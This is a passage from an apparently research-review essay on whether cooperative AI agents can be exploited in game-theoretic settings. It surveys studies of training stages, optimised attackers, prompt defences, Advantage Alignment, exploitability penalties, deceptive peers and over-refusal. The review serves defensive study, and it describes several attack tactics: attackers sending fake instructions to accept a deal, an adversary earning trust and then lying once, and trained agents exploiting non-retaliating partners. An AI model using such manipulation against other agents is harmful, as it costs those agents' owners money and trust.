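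The next stage, instruction-following training, fits the causal claim better. It rewarded the model for obeying explicit constraints on its answers, and it raised cooperation by 11 points in one-shot decisions and 15 in long games. After this stage, cooperation barely changed as the payoffs worsened. However, the estimated fall in sensitivity to payoffs varied widely between runs, and the sensitivity returned in later stages, while cooperation stayed above 50 per cent. If post-training made this model more accommodating in long games, instruction-following training is a likelier cause than training on human preferences.

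### Comparing different companies' models

Jeong tested the influence of RLHF less directly, by comparing models from different families in an iterated prisoner's dilemma in which each model played ten matches against a copy of itself. Mistral 7B, EXAONE 3.5 8B and Claude Sonnet cooperated in every round, Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 95 per cent of rounds and Llama 3.1 8B in 71 per cent. Jeong concludes that the cooperative default isn't purely a product of RLHF and doesn't simply grow with the size of the model or the intensity of its RLHF.

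The model families in this comparison differ in training data and size as well as post-training, so any of these could explain why Llama cooperated less. Comparing base and tuned versions of the same model would isolate the effect of post-training, but Jeong had planned this test but not run it. No outside group had replicated any of the 20 cases in *M-CARE*.

Training may have contributed to Haiku's cooperative default, but Jeong also found that short prompts could reverse it. One Haiku agent received the instruction "Win first, be aggressive, be decisive", and its opponent, also Haiku, received instructions to defend carefully and never lose. Cooperation fell from about 95 to about 20 per cent, although neither prompt mentioned defecting.

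### Training in reasoning

Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve models' reasoning, which could make them less accommodating. The titles of two 2025 papers link reasoning with selfishness: Li and Shirado's *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, and *Corrupted by Reasoning*, whose subtitle describes reasoning models as "free-riders".

The checkpoints that Liu and colleagues tested don't show a consistent effect. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, DeepSeekMath's contributions to the shared pool fell from 36 to 4 per cent, and its volunteering rate from 41 to 14 per cent. Nemotron-Cascade's mathematics stage changed its cooperation rate by only about 1 point, and the programming stage that followed lowered it by 4 points in one-shot decisions and 1 point in long games. Nemotron-Cascade had already gone through RLHF and instruction-following training,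 while DeepSeekMath had gone straight from fine-tuning to mathematics. That might explain the difference, but two models aren't enough to tell.

Reasoning can greatly reduce cooperation without extra training. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos asked models to think step by step before choosing, Llama-3-70B went from cooperating in every round to defecting in nearly all of them. The two Qwen models also moved most of the way toward mutual defection on average, though their results varied widely between runs. The prompt named mutual defection as the game's equilibrium, so the models could use that answer in their reasoning without having to derive it.

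A defector can take little in that game from a model that contributes only 4 per cent of the time, but a lie about the rules might still mislead the model, as one misled GPT-OSS-120B.

### What happened when a defector joined

Most of these experiments paired models with copies of themselves, so they measured cooperation, not exploitability. The exceptions count against the claim that helpfulness and harmlessness training causes exploitability. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also paired the three larger models with the tuned Llama-3-8B, which defected in nearly every round. Against it, the models that had always cooperated with one another cooperated in at most about three of the 50 rounds, so their cooperation depended on their partner's behavior.

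Claude Sonnet behaved similarly when Jeong paired it with a Haiku agent prompted to play aggressively. Sonnet, which had no strategic instructions, never defected first and played much like tit-for-tat. The ten matches included 46 rounds of mutual cooperation and 56 of mutual defection. However, these opponents were easy to recognise, and none had been trained to exploit the model it faced.

Liu and colleagues came close to testing exploitability at different stages of training. They gave every checkpoint scripted records of earlier play and asked for one decision. In one record, the model had cooperated while its partners never did. In another, the partners stopped cooperating after 20 good rounds. A checkpoint that keeps cooperating after either record is probably exploitable. But their main comparison averages the decisions over all the records, including those with cooperative partners,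 so it doesn't show which checkpoints would keep cooperating when their partners didn't.

### An exploiter for each checkpoint

A direct test would train a separate exploiter against each checkpoint of a single model. Nemotron-Cascade would suit this because all seven of its checkpoints are public. The experimenter would freeze each checkpoint, give it the same game and prompt, and allow every exploiter the same amount of practice. Several exploiters per checkpoint would show how much the results depend on luck in training. The effect of a training stage would then be:

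effect of a stage = exploiter's gain after the stage − exploiter's gain before it

The same subtraction for the victim's loss would show how much the agent's owner loses because of the training stage. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the best opponent gains 20 points from an unconditional cooperator and 2 from tit-for-tat. If the gain rose from 2 to 15 after RLHF, that would directly support the claim that RLHF causes exploitability, whereas a fall from 20 to 2 would mean that RLHF had protected the agent.

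A base model might lose because it doesn't understand the game, so the experimenter would also need to quiz each checkpoint on the rules and measure its results against ordinary partners. Neutral names for the moves would prevent the word "cooperate" from influencing the model's choice. Running each exploiter against the other checkpoints would show whether a training stage created a new weakness or left an old one in place.

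The test should include games both with and without messages. A silent opponent can mainly exploit generosity, but one that can send messages can also give orders. Some of the attacks that beat GPT-OSS-120B were fake instructions to accept a deal at once. Training a model to obey explicit constraints could make it more likely to obey an opponent's orders, even if it became no more generous. If exploitability rose only in games with messages, and only after the instruction-following stage, that would suggest that obedience was the problem.

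Nvidia's checkpoints can't separate the effects of helpfulness training from those of harmlessness training. To separate them, an experimenter would have to train three versions of the same fine-tuned model, using reward models for helpfulness, for harmlessness and for both, like those that Tanwar and Atanasova built. Each version would face its own exploiter. The experimenter could also measure how readily each version gives in to a mistaken user. If exploitability comes from a habit learned with users, the versions that give in most to users should also lose most to their exploiters.

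## Making cooperative agents vigilant without making them distrustful

An agent that always defects is safe from exploiters but loses its cooperative partners. Calibrated vigilance, which means trusting a co-player as much as the evidence about it warrants, is harder to achieve. An agent can err by trusting an exploiter, as the GPT-4 agents did when they kept disarming in Welfare Diplomacy. It can also err by punishing an honest partner, as GPT-4 did when it never again cooperated with a player that had defected once. Developers can easily reduce one of these errors by making the other more common, so they need to test a remedy with both exploiters and honest partners.

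### What a single defection proves

Suppose an agent cooperates in the first of ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and its co-player defects. Exploiters always defect. Honest partners play tit-for-tat but defect by accident 5 per cent of the time. If s is the share of exploiters among possible co-players, Bayes' rule gives:

chance that this co-player is an exploiter = s / [s + 0.05 × (1 − s)]

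Now suppose the agent must either cooperate or defect for all nine remaining rounds. Against an exploiter, cooperating earns 0 points and defecting earns 9, so an agent that wrongly trusts its partner ends up 9 points worse off. With an honest partner, cooperating earns 27 points if there are no more accidents. Defecting earns 5 points once and then 1 point a round while the partner retaliates, for a total of 13, so an agent that wrongly punishes its partner ends up 14 points worse off.

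| Exploiters among co-players | Chance that this one is an exploiter | Expected loss from trusting | Expected loss from punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 1.5 | 11.6 |
| 5% | 51% | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| 10% | 69% | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| 50% | 95% | 8.6 | 0.7 |

The agent should keep cooperating if fewer than about 7 per cent of co-players are exploiters, and defect if more are. At 5 per cent, this co-player is slightly more likely than not to be an exploiter, but the agent should still cooperate because it would lose more points by punishing an honest partner than by trusting an exploiter. The right choice depends on the size of these losses as well as the odds. If trusting an exploiter lost the agent 100 points instead of 9, the threshold would fall to about 0.7 per cent.

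The agent can also cooperate once more and see how the co-player responds. Compared with defecting for good, this loses 1 point if the co-player is an exploiter and gains 14 if it is honest. A second chance is therefore worth giving unless more than about 41 per cent of co-players are exploiters. This works only when little is at stake in the next round. If the agent's next move is a large payment, it can't learn much about its partner before it has the most to lose.

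A deployed agent rarely knows what share of the agents it meets will try to exploit it. Training can give it a hidden assumption about that share, because an agent that practises only with cooperative partners, or only against attackers, learns to expect the same behaviour from everyone it meets.

### Describing reciprocity in a prompt

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent how to behave. Piche and colleagues wrote a tit-for-tat prompt for each of their three games. This approach worked in the prisoner's dilemma, where the prompt told the model to play A in the first round and then copy the other agent's last move. Following that rule requires almost no judgement.

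The instructions were harder to apply in Split No-Comm, a game without messages in which two players divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both can see all the values. Each player states how much of each kind it wants, and if the demands exceed the supply, the game divides the items in proportion to the demands. The prompt defined cooperation as demanding everything the agent values more, nothing the other player values more, and half of anything they value equally, and defection as demanding everything. To retaliate correctly, the agent had to work out whether the other player's last demands were fair given the values in that round, and then calculate its own demands from a new set of values.

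In Trust-and-Split, the game with coins and private hands, the agent also has to use the hand that the game reveals afterwards to check whether its partner's message was true.

Prompting failed in both games. Piche and colleagues don't analyse why, but mistakes in applying the rule are a plausible cause. An agent that mistakes one cooperative move for a defection can start the alternating retaliation that two tit-for-tat players fall into after an accident. A leading model might make fewer such mistakes. The models that Piche and colleagues trained for these games had only about 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the untrained model was probably of a similar size.

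### Rules from past attacks

A prompt can also warn an agent about particular tricks. Wang and colleagues had each target model write a short list of notes on its recurring mistakes in the games where their optimised attackers had done the most damage. For bargaining, they used games in which the target had accepted a loss. They then put the notes at the start of the target's prompt and ran the same attacker again, without retraining the target.

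The table shows the target's average surplus in the bargaining game, where an even split gives each player 20 and refusing every offer gives 0.

| Target | Without the notes | With the notes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −25.0 | 7.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | −24.5 | 5.0 | 29.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | −13.1 | 9.3 | 22.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | −17.9 | 1.6 | 19.4 |
| GLM-4.6 | −15.3 | 4.1 | 19.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | −2.4 | 5.7 | 8.1 |

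The notes turned every average loss into a gain, but all six targets still earned less than half the surplus that an even split would have given them. The reported interval for Qwen3-32B's improvement has zero width, which suggests that its result was the same in every game. A surplus of 5 means accepting 35 of the 100 points and leaving the attacker 65, so the notes apparently stopped Qwen from accepting a loss but not from accepting a poor deal. Failed negotiations, which score zero, may explain some of the other low averages.

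In the auction, each attacker could win an item worth 30 to it. Without the notes, some attackers won it for 5 or less, but none did with the notes.

These attackers had no chance to adapt to the notes. Wang and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that the targets also did well against newly optimised attackers in most settings, but that a minority of cases needed further rounds of attack and repair. They give no figures, so the size of the lasting benefit is unknown.

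They also report no games between the improved targets and honest partners. A target could look much safer by their measure just by refusing every offer. That would raise GPT-OSS-120B's score from −25 to 0, which is 25 of the 32 points it gained with the notes. GPT-OSS-120B did make some profitable deals, so it wasn't refusing everything, but the experiment doesn't show how many fair offers the notes would lead it to reject.

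Some protective rules are more likely than others to make an agent too distrustful. An agent that refuses to accept less than its own costs will never reject a profitable deal because of that rule. Ignoring all official notices would protect it from a fake auditor, but could cause trouble in a marketplace that sends real notices.

### How Advantage Alignment rewards reciprocity

Training can teach an agent to reciprocate without anyone defining defection. Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment, a method first developed for small neural networks. It changes how reinforcement learning gives credit for a move.

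An advantage is how much better the rest of a game goes after a move than it does on average. To estimate it, Piche and colleagues played several games from the same starting conditions and compared each game's score with the average of the others. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes a move more likely if the agent's own advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment adds a second term:

credit for a move = A + β × γ × B × P

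- A is the agent's own advantage in the current round.
- B is the co-player's advantage in the same round, which is positive if the co-player does better than usual.
- P is a weighted sum of the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds, so it is positive if the game has been going well for the agent.
- γ is slightly below 1 and makes older rounds count for less within P.
- β sets how much the second term matters.

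The product B × P makes the treatment of a co-player depend on how the agent has fared so far.

| How earlier rounds went for the agent | Moves that help the co-player | Moves that hurt the co-player |
|---|---|---|
| Well | Encouraged | Discouraged |
| Badly | Discouraged | Encouraged |

In Split No-Comm, for example, β is 1 and γ is 0.9. Suppose the co-player took more than its share last round, giving the agent an advantage of −0.5, so P is 0.9 × −0.5, or −0.45. The agent now retaliates, which gives it an advantage of −0.1 and the co-player an advantage of −0.4. The credit is −0.1 + (0.9 × −0.4 × −0.45), or about +0.06, so training makes retaliation more likely even though the agent's own advantage from it was negative. If last round's advantage had been +0.5, the same move would have a credit of about −0.26 and become less likely.

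If β, the strength of the second term, is too small, the agents become greedy, as they do under ordinary reinforcement learning. If it is too large, they can learn to harm themselves, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. For each game, Piche and colleagues chose the smallest value that reliably moved training away from greed.

They also had agents play about half their training games against earlier versions of themselves. Without these varied opponents, the average score in Split No-Comm fell from 111.4 to 82.7, about what two constant defectors earn. But the varied opponents weren't enough by themselves. When Piche and colleagues kept them but set β to zero, every run became greedy.

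The method needs both players' rewards during training, which is easy when a developer controls both. The finished agent needs only its own prompt.

### What the trained agents did

The results for Split No-Comm show how the agents treated different partners. All scores are averages per round, and the agents' own scores are also averaged over eight training runs.

| First player | Second player | First player's score | Second player's score |
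|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 109.8 | 109.8 |
| Always defects | Always defects | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| Always cooperates | Always defects | 68.3 | 141.7 |
| Advantage Alignment | Always defects | 82.0 | 86.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | Always cooperates | 134.0 | 102.7 |

The trained agents reached about 86 per cent of the highest possible joint score with each other, which implies that an equal share of that maximum is about 128 points. A defector earned 14 points more than this share against an unconditional cooperator, but 41 points less than it against a trained agent. A co-player facing a trained agent earned more by always cooperating (102.7 points) than by always defecting.

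The pattern was similar in Trust-and-Split, where the trained agents scored 26.2 and their greedy opponents scored 30.0. Agents trained on the joint score had scored only 17.5. The opponent that learned to cooperate with frozen Advantage Alignment agents could have sent them the same false claims that worked on GPT-OSS-120B, but it found no way to profit from doing so.

The trained agents were less considerate toward partners that never retaliated. In Split No-Comm, they gained about 6 points over full cooperation when paired with an unconditional cooperator, which lost about 25. In Trust-and-Split, they outscored the cooperator 44.9 to 37.1, but both scored below the 50 available from full cooperation, so the result was unequal without being exploitation in the full sense.

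This fits the formula because the agent's own gain still counts in full through A. An agent can judge its partners accurately and still take advantage of the weak ones. A developer who objects to this exploitation has to discourage it separately.

Training also failed in two of the eight runs for each of Split No-Comm and Trust-and-Split. These runs ended in persistent greed, and the averages in the table include them. If the agents from those two runs played exactly like constant defectors, agents from the other six must have averaged about 119 with copies of themselves and about 131 against unconditional cooperators, who would have earned about 114. So the agents from the successful runs cooperated better than the table suggests, but they still took advantage of unconditional cooperators.

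A developer could catch a greedy run before release by having the agent play a copy of itself and checking for a score close to 82.5. But discarding a quarter of training runs would be expensive for a large model, and the method may not work on other models without adjustment. Piche and colleagues tried it on Olmo3 7B in Trust-and-Split, with the settings they had used for Qwen. All three runs broke down after roughly 400 training steps and began producing malformed output. They didn't tune the settings for Olmo3, so the failure is better evidence that the training is delicate than that Olmo3 can't learn reciprocity.

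### Penalising exploitability

A more direct approach is to include exploitability in the reward. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, proposed this objective:

objective = payoff − (a × exploitability) − (b × collusion) − (c × harm to others)

The weights a, b and c vary by game. Collusion means coordination that benefits the players at others' expense, such as two bidders both bidding low. The measure of exploitability is how much a few scripted adversaries gain over the agent. A better adversary might gain more, so this measure isn't a worst case.

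Arumugam and colleagues trained two small models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5-4B, to imitate scripted strategies such as tit-for-tat. They then applied reinforcement learning in five games. The table shows exploitability (lower is better) at each stage. Each game uses its own units, so the rows aren't comparable.

| Game | Gemma: original | Imitation | Full training | Qwen: original | Imitation | Full training |
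|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 5.00 | 3.13 | 1.25 |
| Auction | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Bargaining over one item | 0.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Bargaining over several items | 0.06 | 6.03 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 1.72 | 2.03 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.00 |

Full training made the models less exploitable in five of the ten cases and more exploitable in four, with no change in one. The most encouraging result is Qwen's in the prisoner's dilemma. Before training, Qwen scored 5.00, the largest possible gap per round, as if it had cooperated with a defector every time. Training cut that gap by three-quarters and raised Qwen's payoff with more cooperative partners from 1.64 to 2.38 points a round, so it became more vigilant without losing the benefits of cooperation.

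Gemma had little room to improve in that game. Its score of 0.63 is the same as tit-for-tat would get against a constant defector, which is a loss of 5 points over eight rounds, or 0.625 per round. The paper's detailed results give 0.703 instead, but they also show no improvement from the original model to the fully trained one.

Imitation made the models more exploitable in five cases, including all four in bargaining. Arumugam and colleagues attribute this to the cooperative examples, which taught the models to concede too much. They say imitation increased exploitability consistently across all games, but their figures show improvements in four cases. Kuhn poker, which is played with three cards, is purely competitive, so success there doesn't show that an agent can stay cooperative. Qwen's exploitability of zero in that game comes from the best point in training. By the end, it had risen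 to 0.85, higher than before training.

It is also unclear how much the penalties contributed. The training compares each attempt at a game with the average of several attempts. If every attempt has the same penalty, subtracting the average removes it:

(payoff − penalty) − (average payoff − penalty) = payoff − average payoff

Arumugam and colleagues recognise this problem and say they solved it by calculating the penalty separately for each attempt. But their published procedure uses one shared penalty for all attempts, which would cancel in the same way. If they ran the published version, the gains came from ordinary practice against varied partners. They didn't include a comparison with agents trained on payoff alone, which would have helped to settle where the gains came from.

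### Judging the source as well as the argument

When agents solve problems together, each has to decide whose answer to believe, often without being able to check it. A peer's past answers are useful evidence. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) found that giving small models this record wasn't enough to make them rely on it. They trained Qwen 2.5-3B on maths questions with one peer that was always right and one that was always wrong, and it answered 86.5 per cent correctly. When the peers swapped roles for the final question, its accuracy fell only to 81.1 per cent, so it was making little use of their records and mostly judging the latest explanations.

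One remedy, Epistemic Context Learning, splits the task into two steps. The model first reads only its peers' answers to five earlier questions and names the most trustworthy peer. Those answers aren't marked as right or wrong, so the model has to work out which were correct. It then receives the new question, the peers' new answers and its earlier judgement, but not the earlier answers. Because the model judges who has been reliable before it reads the new arguments, a persuasive argument can't influence that judgement.

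Zhou and colleagues tested this with one honest peer and three deceptive ones, whose explanations contained small errors that led to wrong answers. The table shows the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro questions when it could read the peers' reasoning. In the last column, the peer with the good record gives a wrong answer.

| Model | Alone | With peers, no record | With the two-step method | Trusted peer turns wrong |
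|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 70.0% | 78.9% | 90.0% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.1% | 71.1% | 82.2% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 91.1% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 84.4% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 87.8% | 98.9% | 65.6% |

The two Qwen models received extra training that rewarded them for naming the right peer, while the larger models received only the two-step prompts. The method helped all five models resist three deceivers when only one peer was honest. The test had only 90 questions, so a difference of 2 or 3 points means little, but most gains were much larger.

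The last column shows that when the trusted peer was wrong, Gemini 3 Flash did 20 points worse than it would have done alone. An adversary could exploit this by answering honestly until it had a good record and then lying once about something important. GPT-5-mini lost far less, probably because it checked the trusted peer's answer more carefully.

Every group in the main tests contained exactly one reliable peer, so choosing one peer and doubting the rest was always a good policy. The results don't show whether the method would make an agent ignore useful corrections in a group where everybody was honest and competent. On a harder science test, the Qwen models identified the reliable peer in only 40 to 53 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

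### Training travellers to ignore bad directions

Records don't help an agent that can't identify the others. In *CONSCIENTIA*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) had 150 travellers find their way around a simplified New York while 100 adversaries tried to talk them into taking routes past billboards. The travellers also gave one another directions, and everyone's identity was hidden. A traveller that rejected all advice would avoid manipulation but lose honest help.

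All the agents started as copies of Qwen3-4B. After each simulation, the researchers labelled examples of behaviour as desirable or undesirable, had a larger model generate more examples, and trained the agents to favour the desirable ones. They repeated this for ten generations. The adversaries trained too, so the travellers faced changing attacks.

Sinha and colleagues measured excess caution directly:

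over-refusal = helpful suggestions not followed / all helpful suggestions

A suggestion counted as helpful if it came from another traveller and led to a place without a billboard. This definition may overstate the problem, because such a place can still be in the wrong direction.

Over-refusal fell in later generations, while the travellers still rejected more than 90 per cent of the adversaries' suggestions. The share of travellers who reached their destination rose from 46.0 per cent before training to 57.3 per cent in the tenth generation, or 17 more out of 150. This probably exaggerates the improvement, because the tenth generation was the best of the ten.

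Even in the eighth generation, the safest, 70.7 per cent of travellers still passed a billboard. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to delayed or indirect influence, but repeated suggestions could also explain it. A traveller that rejects 90 per cent of bad suggestions and hears ten of them has a 35 per cent chance of rejecting them all. The figure also includes travellers that reached a billboard without anyone persuading them.

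One generation reached its destinations most often, and a different one best avoided billboards. The tenth generation had the best overall score under Sinha and colleagues' measure, which gives a completed journey and a billboard visit equal and opposite weight. If a billboard visit stood for something worse, such as sending money to a fraudster, a developer might reasonably choose the eighth.
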